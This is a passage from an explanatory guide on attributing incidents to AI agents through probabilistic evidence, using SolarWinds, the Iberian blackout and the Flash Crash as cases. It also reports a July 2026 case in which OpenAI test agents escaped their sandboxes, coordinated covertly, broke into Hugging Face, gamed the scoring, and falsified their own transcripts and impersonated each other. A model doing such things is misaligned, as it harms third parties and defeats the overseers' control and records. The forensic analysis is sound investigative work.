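Slow banks could have led to rejections under the old limit too. The investigator can check how long each payment waited before it was rejected. The wait would be about 2 seconds under the old limit and about 0.2 seconds under the new one.

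The last step needs explaining, because a payment network should survive the loss of one group out of 30. The payments that group 12 rejected may have gone to the other 29 groups and overloaded them, or a storage fault may have happened to stop the network in the same second. The investigator can't tell from the table which explanation is right, and so needs the other groups' traffic records.

### Why an identifier can outweigh a close time

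A request number is a label that a program attaches to one command so that other systems can refer to it. The one in the table has eight characters with 16 possible values each. If the program picks the numbers at random, an unrelated command has a 1 in 16^8, or about 1 in 4.3 billion, chance of carrying the same one. An unrelated configuration command had about a 1 in 430 chance of falling in the five-second window. The number also links the two records just as well if the clocks disagree or the steps are days apart.

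A matching request number is weaker evidence than the one-in-4.3-billion odds of a chance match imply, because someone who plants a log entry can copy a request number as easily as a time. Some systems also restart their numbering every day, and a program that gets no reply may resend a command under the same number. The investigator should find out how the system assigns numbers before relying on a match.

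A credential, such as a password or a digital key, ties a command to an account. It doesn't distinguish between the 40 commands that the agent sends each day, or between the agent and a contractor's script that uses the agent's key. But organisations that share no request numbers may still find the same credential in their records, which is how OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations of the July 2026 attack.

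Identifiers work best for the early steps, such as showing that the command the agent sent is the one that changed group 12's limit. They can't show that losing group 12 was enough to overload 29 other groups, because that depends on how the network works.

### A chain is limited by its weakest link

Suppose the investigator has weighed all the evidence and gives each link a probability that it holds, assuming that the links before it do:

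- The control server received the agent's command: 0.99
- That command changed group 12's limit: 0.98
- The new limit made group 12 reject payments: 0.9
- Group 12's rejections stopped the network: 0.6

The probability that the whole chain holds is the product:

**0.99 × 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.52**

The product cannot exceed the lowest figure in it, here 0.6. If the investigator proved the first two links beyond doubt, the product would rise only to 0.54. If the other groups' traffic records raised the last link from 0.6 to 0.95, the product would rise to 0.83. Investigators tend to have the best evidence about the agent's own actions, because the agent keeps a log, but more work on that log would barely raise the product here.

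The 52% is the probability that the command stopped the network by this particular route. If the command might also have stopped the network by another route, the probability that it was the cause is higher.

Multiplying the probabilities can also mislead an investigator who gives every step the same default value. Twenty steps at 95% each give 36%, although a chain of 20 well-recorded steps is usually stronger evidence than a chain of four. Splitting a step into smaller ones shouldn't lower the overall probability unless it reveals a new reason for doubt.

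### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists use process tracing to work out the causes of single events, such as a war or an election result. The method classifies tests by what passing or failing them would prove.

A claim must pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing gives it little support. For example, if the agent's command stopped the network, the control server must have received the command before the stop. Suppose the chance of finding a record of this is 99% if the command was the cause and 50% if it wasn't. Like any proof that the command came first, finding the record can at most about double the odds that the command was the cause. Failing to find it multiplies those odds by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, which nearly rules out the command as the cause.

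A *smoking-gun test*, by contrast, can strongly support a hypothesis but does little to rule it out. Suppose the investigator finds that group 12 rejected payments after waiting 0.2 seconds for an answer. Hardly anything except the new limit would produce that pattern. But the servers often lose their records of waiting times when they restart, so the chance of finding the pattern is only 40% even if the limit caused the rejections. If the chance is 0.1% when the limit didn't cause them, finding the pattern multiplies the odds that it did by 400. Not finding it multiplies those odds by about 0.6, which does little to clear the agent.

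Very few records can both confirm a claim and eliminate its rivals. It usually makes sense to start with hoop tests, which are often easy to run and can quickly rule out wrong explanations, and then look for smoking guns that support one of the remaining explanations.

### SolarWinds

A recorded chain of events can connect an action to a harm that comes weeks later. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to monitor their computer systems. SolarWinds signed an affected file on 24 March, which marked it as genuine, and customers installed it as part of an ordinary update. FireEye, the security company that discovered the attack, named the code SUNBURST and described it on 13 December in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020).

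FireEye reported "an initial dormant period of up to two weeks". The code checked how long ago the computer had written the file to disk, and did nothing until a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days had passed. If a customer's computer wrote the file on 1 April, the code could not contact the intruders before 13 April.

FireEye's researchers learned the latency by taking the code apart, and it provides a hoop test. Traffic that began five days after the file arrived did not come from this code, unless the computer's clock or the file's recorded time was wrong. There is no equally firm upper limit, because the code also held back while certain security programs were running and could wait up to nine hours between attempts to make contact.

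*SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) explains that when the code made contact, it began by looking up internet addresses that contained the name of the victim's network in encoded form and an ID calculated partly from details of the individual computer. An organisation that had kept a record of its computers' lookups could decode the addresses and find its own name, which is far stronger evidence than any match in timing.

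The name showed that the code had run and tried to make contact, but Eckels and colleagues warn that it doesn't show the intruders went any further. An investigator could check for the next step by looking for a reply that directed the code to a second server for detailed commands. CrowdStrike examined an earlier step by analysing the tool that had inserted SUNBURST while SolarWinds was assembling Orion, as Rapid7 (2021) describes.

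The intruders' later steps were harder to trace. FireEye found that they routinely removed their tools and never moved between a victim's machines with the credentials they had used to get in, so an investigator who followed a single credential would have lost them. FireEye suggested looking instead for one machine that logged in to many others under several accounts, because that rarely happens in normal work.

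An AI agent can create a similar delay by scheduling a job. If the payment agent had set up a job three weeks earlier to lower the time limit at 14:07:30, the agent's log might show nothing just before the stop. The job's number in the scheduler's records would let investigators find the original command.

### Would the network have stopped anyway?

Even a complete chain doesn't show what would have happened without the agent's command. Suppose the servers needed a digital certificate to communicate with the banks, and it was due to expire at 14:15 and nobody had renewed it. The network would have stopped at 14:15 anyway. The agent still caused the stop at 14:07, because without the command the network would have run for another eight minutes. But if the outage lasted three hours, the command clearly added only those eight minutes.

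The plain test for a cause gives the wrong answer when either of two actions would have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose an engineer sent group 12 the same lower limit at the same moment as the agent. Removing either command alone would not have kept the network running, so by this test neither was a cause. The intermediate events can help show which change took effect. If group 12's error messages include version 318, the agent's change was the one in force. If both changes were in force, the finding should list both as causes.

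Replaying the action on a copy of the system is the most direct way to find out what would have happened without it. The operator restores the copy to its state just before 14:07:30, feeds it the payments that the real network recorded, and runs it many times with the command and many times without it. Suppose the copy stops in 18 of 20 runs with the command and one of 20 without it. About one of the 18 stops would have happened anyway, so the command caused about 17 of them, or 94%. This assumes that the command never prevents a stop that would otherwise have happened.

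A third set of runs could use a command that sets the limit to 2 seconds again. If the copy still stops, the lower limit wasn't the cause, and any configuration change at that moment might have done the same damage.

A replay can fail to reproduce a real fault if the copy differs from the original, as Microsoft's weaker test machines did. Replaying recorded payments can also understate the load, because real customers would retry any payment that failed. The investigator should first check that the copy can reproduce an earlier failure with a known cause.

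The operator should replay the recorded command rather than ask the agent to repeat its task, because a language model may choose a different command each time. But rerunning the agent can help test the separate claim that releasing the new model led to the harm. If the new model lowers the limit in 30 of 100 reruns and the previous model does so in 28, the release probably made little difference.

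### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Engineers can simulate a national blackout, though they can't rerun it on the real grid. Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 local time on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two from operators that the blackout had not affected. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel worked in two phases, publishing the sequence of events in October 2025 and its final report on the root causes in March 2026.

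The blackout happened because voltage rose too high. Power stations can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is power that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. They also disconnect automatically if the voltage becomes dangerous for their equipment. When a station that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises further and makes other stations disconnect.

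ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, gives the sequence almost second by second:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
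| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

These times did not explain why individual generators had disconnected. Modern Power Systems reports that in October the panel could time the disconnections at 12:33:17 to fractions of a second but did not know what had caused most of them. Some were still unexplained in March. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026) quotes the final report's explanation that the recordings were missing or didn't show the fault. The generators' owners all told the panel that they had no such data.

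The missing recordings matter because ENTSO-E found that many generators' protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. A timestamp alone cannot distinguish a generator that disconnected too early, and so helped to cause the blackout, from one that disconnected to avoid damage from a dangerous voltage.

The panel also warned that it could not always determine the exact order of events, because some data was not synchronised accurately enough, and that its list might omit some disconnections. The grid's frequency provided a partial check, since frequency falls when a grid loses generation. Modern Power Systems reports that the change in frequency indicated a loss of perhaps more than 1,100 megawatts at 12:33:17, compared with about 930 in the list.

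The panel could still explain the blackout as a whole. Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, had only about 58% of their capacity connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch them on by hand and ran out of time. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less than expected under the rules. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little room between normal operating voltages and the level at which generators disconnect.

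"There is no single cause," said Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president (quoted in Euronews, 2026). Power Magazine reports that none of the factors would have caused the collapse alone. As with Microsoft's outage, each could still be a cause. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so the lack of those reserves probably counts as a cause by the plain test.

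If an AI agent had changed a solar plant's output at 12:32:55, the timestamp in its log would have been within two seconds of the first large disconnection. Investigators would still have had to explain what caused the voltage swings that began at 10:30 and why some reactors had not been connected.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

The Flash Crash is a test of whether more precise records would settle this kind of argument. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies' share prices, fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It recovered nearly all of the loss in the next 15 minutes, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) in *The Flash Crash*.

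The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gave the official account of the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main steps. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-mini contracts, which are bets on the level of the S&P 500 share index. There were 75,000 contracts to sell. The algorithm that handled the sale was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster whenever other people traded more. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts and buyers had almost disappeared. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

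The headline *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*, in the trade magazine WatersTechnology, overstated this evidence. The sale was large and began before the crash, so it passed a hoop test. To be a smoking gun, it would have to be a kind of sale that hardly ever happens without a crash. Nautilus reports that the exchange argued such trades were too small or too common to explain so extreme an event. The official account described the sale as the largest change in any trader's daily position that year. Both can be true, because the number of similar trades, like the number of similar commands from an agent, depends on what counts as similar.

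The market data company Nanex objected that the fund had sold most of its contracts after prices reached their lowest point, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). The official figures are consistent with this. If the fund sold 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, it had 40,000 left, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The disagreement is about whether selling the first 35,000 was enough to cause the crash.

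FOW reports that between 2:32 and 2:45, the investors whom the regulators classed as fundamental sellers sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, and the fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Subtracting the fund's 35,000 from the sales leaves 45,000, fewer than the buyers bought. But the subtraction shows what would have happened without the fund only if everyone else would have traded in the same way, and many of them were reacting to the falling price.

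Kirilenko and colleagues later used more detailed records, which covered every E-mini trade over four days and showed the accounts involved, the time to the nearest second and the order of trades within each second. They found that the fastest traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. The traders who normally buy from sellers and soon resell never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. These findings support the official explanation but don't independently confirm it, because the official report drew on an early version of the same research.

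Aldrich and colleagues examined the day at millisecond resolution and also supported the official account. They blamed the state of the market together with a large sale carried out in a "particularly dislocating manner", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. US officials had put forward a different explanation in 2015, when police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from home. The US government accused him of spoofing, or placing orders with no intention of trading in order to move the price. Fortune (2016) reports the researchers' conclusion that Sarao was active in the market that day but probably did not cause the crash.

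Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) adds a step that the official account had not emphasised. Some traders normally buy a share or contract where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which keeps its prices in different markets close. Menkveld and Yueshen offer "suggestive evidence" that this trading broke down, leaving the fund to rely on the buyers in one market. A summary of their work in INSEAD Knowledge reports that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. If they are right, the exchange's objection is much weaker, because a sale that is harmless on most days could cause a crash on a day when this trading had broken down.

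The more detailed records settled many questions about who traded and in what order, and they made Sarao a much less likely cause. They could not show whether the market would have crashed if the fund had not sold. Nobody can rerun that afternoon without the fund to find out, because the other traders would know what was coming. Nearly six years after the crash, WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* described its cause as unknown.

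The payment network is easier to test because its servers will usually respond to the same command in the same way. But if dozens of agents were adjusting the network in response to one another, removing one command would change what all the other agents did next. Investigators would have to run the replay many times, with copies of the agents as well as the servers, to find out how often the network stopped without that command.

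## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while exchanging messages about how to do it. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use one particular flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in sandboxes, computer environments with no access to the internet or to each other. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got out of the sandboxes through Artifactory, a server that supplied their software packages, and also used it to leave messages for one another.

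Because OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack, the case can show which kinds of evidence would have led an investigator to those agents and which would have misled the investigator.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the agents' side of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them study the agents' records on its premises. This table combines their approximate times with two exact ones from Hugging Face:

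| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents start their ExploitGym tasks |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Earliest agent action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose files |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
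| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last agent action that Hugging Face recovered |

### A release date that pointed to the wrong model

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Anyone who compared the attack with a calendar of releases would not have found that model there. They would have suspected GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, the date of the first action in Hugging Face's records. The other 5% or so of the agents did run Sol, but inside the test and without the classifiers that block dangerous requests to the public version.

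OpenAI's agents caused the harm, but the public launch of the model did not contribute to it. The first agents started more than a day before the launch on 9 July, and OpenAI was running them. If OpenAI had cancelled the launch and left the test running, the same agents would have had the same access. OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to earlier agents, which left messages on Artifactory in May and gained administrator access to it on 26 June.

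The attack may even have begun before the launch. The earliest action that Hugging Face recovered took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was 7:28 p.m. on 8 July in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. If the launch date of 9 July is in California time, the action came at least four and a half hours before the launch.

Sol still did some of the damage. According to OpenAI, one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and others read restricted data. Sol's share of the activity also depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI searched its transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning, for agents that had used the main message board. It found 1,196, of which 122 were Sol agents. That is about 10%, twice Sol's share of the attackers.

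### How the two companies found the connection

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the attack. By then Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but it did not know which model had carried them out. It wrongly suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download.

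OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI reports that nothing connected this activity to the attack at first. The alert came more than five days after the last recovered action against Hugging Face, so a search for events close together in time would not have connected them either.

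On 20 July, the companies compared identifiers and found that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside hosting service. When they told Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised the incidents were the same. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

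The hostname is probably the strongest of these matches. The agents found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The agents got into the storage account the same way, with an exposed credential belonging to one of the hosting service's users. But an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use OpenAI's Artifactory server. Someone could have planted the server's name to frame OpenAI, but that would not explain why OpenAI's agents stored files in the same account that Hugging Face found.

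The two companies had also collected this evidence separately. Hugging Face's announcement had not named the server or the storage account, so it could not have prompted OpenAI to look for them.

### Matching the agents' logs with Hugging Face's

Hugging Face later matched logs from the agents' sandboxes with logs from its own platform. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the resulting timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions.

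The platform logs could show whether Hugging Face's servers received an agent's request and how they responded. An action that appears only in a sandbox log may have failed, or the agent may have aimed it at someone else.

Hugging Face's own logs could confirm only part of the timeline. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents first entered its production systems on 11 July. They had taken 28% of the recovered actions in the previous two days, many of them while escaping from their sandboxes, where Hugging Face had no servers to record them. Later on 11 July, the agents gained full control of at least one production machine, and from then on any logs stored only on that machine were no longer an independent record.

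OpenAI reports that a program on the compromised servers checked for new commands every five seconds. If an agent posted a command at a random moment, the server would pick it up between zero and five seconds later. An investigator who allowed only one second between command and effect would have failed to match at least 80% of the commands to their effects, even with perfect clocks.

The platform logs were also poor evidence of how many agents took part. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". But OpenAI's transcripts showed about 700 agents. The agents shared stolen credentials on the message board, so two requests with the same credential could have come from different agents. An investigator would need the transcripts to find out which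 agent had sent a request.

The transcripts also changed the account of why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. An AI model classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the scoring and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These percentages are rough because the team did not check the classifications carefully and the two motives overlap.

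### An action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face's 17,600 actions cover about 108 hours, which is an average of one every 22 seconds. If they fell evenly at random, the formula for accidental matches gives the chance that an unrelated moment would come within 10 seconds after one of them:

**1 − e^(−10/22) ≈ 0.37**

If a Hugging Face server had failed for an unrelated reason during those 108 hours, there would have been a 37% chance of finding an agent's action in the 10 seconds before the failure. Finding one would therefore have had a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.37, or about 2.7, as evidence that the agent caused the failure.

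The real actions were far from even. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the total for each day, from which an investigator can calculate separate figures:

| Day | Actions | Average gap | Chance of an action in the previous 10 seconds | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21 s | 39% | 2.6 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 s | 12% | 8.1 |
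| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 s | 59% | 1.7 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 s | 36% | 2.8 |
| 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 45 s | 20% | 5.1 |

A match on 10 July could be nearly five times as strong as the same match on 11 July, when the agents broke into production. The actions probably also came in bursts within each day, so even these daily figures are rough.

The result also depends on what counts as an action. Hugging Face grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. If each cluster counted as one event at a single moment, the average gap would be 62 seconds and the chance of an accidental match would fall from 37% to 15%. But the total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and any missing ones would raise the chance.

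Late on 4 July, a few days before the attack, OpenAI's Artifactory server became unavailable, which OpenAI attributes to a sustained high volume of agent activity. With so much activity, the log would almost certainly contain an action from the last few seconds before the outage. But removing that action would probably not have kept the server running, because the total load caused the outage. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert only on 5 July, so the outage began before the alert.

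### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts OpenAI gave METR and Redwood had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them.

They began with entries where the real time appeared, for example in the output of a date command or in a fresh timestamp on a web page. They then assumed that the entries between two known times were evenly spaced. Suppose entry 100 in a transcript shows 14:00:00 and entry 160 shows 14:10:00. Entry 130 is halfway between, so its estimated time is 14:05:00. If the agent had spent the first five minutes waiting for one slow command and the later entries were evenly spaced, the real time of entry 130 would be about 14:07:27.

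The team tested the method about 139,000 times by removing a known time, estimating it from nearby times, and comparing the two. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the errors were no more than about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours.

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Known times tend to cluster, so most of the tests covered stretches of transcript with many other known times nearby. Wijk and colleagues warn that estimates in stretches with few known times, or near the start or end of a transcript, may be off by hours.

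OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The team already had known times for 10 of them, which were right to within a few seconds. It had estimated the other 10, and those estimates were right to within a few minutes. Ten checks are too few to rule out serious errors in the estimates. If one estimate in ten were off by hours, 10 random checks would still have a 35% chance of missing every bad one.

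The method is precise enough to show that the agents found credentials on 10 July and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but not to match events within seconds. If the times of Hugging Face's 17,600 actions could be off by a minute in either direction, the 10-second window would have to grow to 130 seconds, and the chance of an accidental match would be more than 99%.

Comparing the reports also requires checking their time zones. Wijk and colleagues give the agents' actions in UTC but their own visits to OpenAI in Pacific time, which was seven hours behind. OpenAI describes an agent reading a secret key "shortly before midnight on July 11" and using it around midnight to gain administrator-level access, but gives no time zone. These times appear to be in UTC. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several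 clusters of machines in under 13 hours, and Wijk and colleagues put the first code at about 16:00 UTC on 11 July. Midnight Pacific time came 15 hours after that, too late to fit within the 13 hours, while midnight UTC came only eight hours after.

### A run that ended 22 seconds later

One of the first agents to falsify a command's result in its own transcript stopped about 22 seconds later. Wijk and colleagues infer that it probably made an error that crashed its own machine or the software that ran its commands.

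The order of the two events is fairly certain because both are in the same transcript, and the falsified result comes before the end. The 22-second gap is much less certain because it depends on an estimated time near the end of a transcript, where the method is least reliable. The real gap could be several minutes or more.

Suppose the run had up to a day left and was equally likely to stop at any moment. The chance that it would stop within 22 seconds by coincidence is 22/86,400, or about 1 in 3,900. Widening the window to five minutes, to allow for timing errors, raises the chance to 1 in 288. But the team found falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, and might have remarked on any run that ended so soon afterwards. With 96 such runs, the chance of at least one such coincidence is about 2% for the 22-second window and 28% for the five-minute window.

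The agent may also have kept running after its transcript ended. When the team traced a sample of messages to the agents that had probably written them, three were dated between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the writer's transcript stopped. Agents on the message board also often recruited others that were low on computing budget to try risky experiments. Those agents' runs would have ended soon even if the experiments were harmless.

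A crash is still a reasonable explanation, because falsifying a result meant interfering with the software that ran the agent's commands. The team also reports that failed attempts disabled other agents. But many agents falsified results and carried on working. An error report from the agent's machine would be much better evidence than the 22 seconds.

### Seven runs that stopped together

On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned others to stop a risky experiment because the agents trying it had gone silent. Wijk and colleagues found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. At most four stopped in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours.

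Timing errors matter less here because five minutes is much longer than the typical 12-second error. But all seven times come from the ends of transcripts, so some stops may belong in a different interval.

Sixteen hours contain 192 five-minute intervals. If the warning were unrelated to the stops, it would have had only a 1 in 192 chance of coming just after the busiest interval, so the two are very likely connected. But the agent sent the warning because others had gone silent, so a warning would tend to follow a burst of stops whatever had caused them. The match is therefore good evidence that the agent had noticed something real, but much weaker evidence that the experiment caused the stops.

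Something else could have stopped the seven agents. They ran in isolated environments called containers, which sometimes reset without warning, and many reset that same evening. At about 01:30 on 12 July, far more agents stopped together, including all 11 that an AI model had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The team suspects that an outside process shut those agents down, but doesn't know which. The choice of a 16-hour period also matters, because seven stops would not have been the highest count in a period that included 12 July.

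Wijk and colleagues did not have time to confirm that the agents had caused their own exits. The most useful check would be whether the seven agents that exited had been trying the experiment. If 20 of 200 active agents were trying it and the exits were random, the chance that all seven were among those 20 would be about 1 in 29 million. If only one of the seven had been trying it, the experiment would explain little about the exits.

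### Falsified and missing records

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag in the permitted way. In the cases the team saw, the agents falsified results to fool the scorer, not people. All the falsified results the team found were small, obvious tests. More careful falsification would have been harder to detect, and the search missed several cases the team found by other means.

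The 7% figure is the share of transcripts that contain at least one falsified result, so the share of entries that are false is much smaller. If each of the 96 transcripts had 10 false entries, and the average transcript had 5,000 entries, about 1 entry in 6,800 would be false. But an agent is more likely to falsify an entry when doing so helps it, so an investigator who relies on a particular entry should ask what the agent stood to gain by changing it.

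The names on the message board were unreliable too, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that the holder had used its real name. Wijk and colleagues dealt with this by tracing messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

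They also used this tracing to measure how much data was missing. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, and the likely author of another six. From this, they estimate that their data covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts stop early, and container resets erased parts of others. An action's absence from the data is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that it never happened.

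OpenAI decided which records the team saw. It set the dates the investigation covered and supplied an initial selection of about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check by OpenAI suggested that this selection held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied the 1,196 transcripts it had found by searching for use of the message board, including some from the first selection. The team discovered the falsified results only while working with this larger set.

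OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, but Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own report drew partly on their work, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

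The transcripts were too long for the team to read in full, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read them. The team found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The team did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. Hugging Face had used a different developer's model, GLM-5.2, to analyze the attack because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the data. An investigator who needs a model to read the logs should choose one that is not suspected of involvement in the incident.

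The message board's records could also have been altered before OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had enough control of the machines running Artifactory that they could feasibly have changed or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues saw failed attempts to delete messages and think it unlikely that agents altered much, but they had no transcripts from the 19th to check. If someone outside OpenAI had held a hash of the board's contents from 13 July, the team could have tested whether the messages from the attack had changed since then.

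## Combining the evidence and stating a finding

For the payment network, the investigator now has a release date, a match in the agent's log and a record from the network itself. The prior odds that the agent's command stopped the network were 1 to 50. This table shows how far each piece of evidence moves them:

| Evidence counted | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 50 | 2.0% |
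| Release date alone | 1.2 | 1.2 to 50 | 2.3% |
| Log match alone | 73 | 73 to 50 | 59% |
| Log match and request number | 73 × 20 | 1,460 to 50 | 97% |

The ratio of 20 is illustrative. The network's error messages trace the first rejected payments to configuration version 318, which is labelled with the number of the agent's request. Suppose the chance of finding this is 90% if the command caused the stop and 4.5% if it didn't. The 4.5% covers the possibility that the command was harmless but happened to change the group that failed first, and the possibility that someone copied a real request number into a false log entry. It holds only if the agent could not write to the network's records.

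If the network's record showed only that the control server had received the command, the ratio would be at most about 5. Proof of receipt nearly rules out a planted entry, but the server also receives harmless commands.

The 97% must also be consistent with the chain of steps from the command to the failure. An investigator who is only 60% sure that losing group 12 could stop the whole network cannot be 97% sure that the command stopped it that way. Either the command worked by another route or one of the estimates is wrong. The traffic records of the other 29 groups could settle this. Suppose they show that those groups easily carried the extra payments, a result 50 times as likely if the command was not the cause as if it was. The probability would then fall from 97% to about 37%.

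### Changing the prior odds and the error rate

Nobody can measure the prior odds precisely, or q, the chance of a false match from falsification or a serious clock error. The investigator should therefore repeat the calculation with other values:

| Prior odds | Evidence | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Log match | 99% | 95% | 69% |
| 1 to 4 | Log match and request number | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |
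| 1 to 50 | Log match | 84% | 59% | 15% |
| 1 to 50 | Log match and request number | 99% | 97% | 78% |
| 1 to 1,000 | Log match | 21% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 1 to 1,000 | Log match and request number | 84% | 59% | 15% |

The log match alone doesn't support a firm conclusion, because the probability that the command was the cause ranges from under 1% to 99%, depending on the prior odds and the chance of a false match. When the request number is included, the command is more likely than not to be the cause in eight of the nine combinations. The exception combines very low prior odds with a one in ten chance of a false match.

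The investigator can also report the prior odds at which the conclusion would change, so that readers who disagree with the choice of 1 to 50 can apply their own. When q is 1%, the log match and request number together make the command the probable cause if the prior odds were better than 1 to 1,460. With the log match alone, the prior odds would have to be better than 1 to 73.

The release date makes little difference whatever the prior odds. Even at 1 to 4, it raises the probability only from 20% to 23%.

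### Counting the same evidence twice

The investigator may multiply two likelihood ratios only if the second takes account of the evidence already counted. Writing E₁ and E₂ for the two pieces of evidence and C for "the command caused the stop":

**combined ratio = [P(E₁ given C) / P(E₁ given not C)] × [P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given not C and E₁)]**

This is why the table never multiplies the log match by the release date. The model is 17 days old whether or not the agent's command did any damage, so once the investigator knows which command the agent sent and when, the second fraction is close to 1. Multiplying by 1.2 would raise the 59% to 64% without justification.

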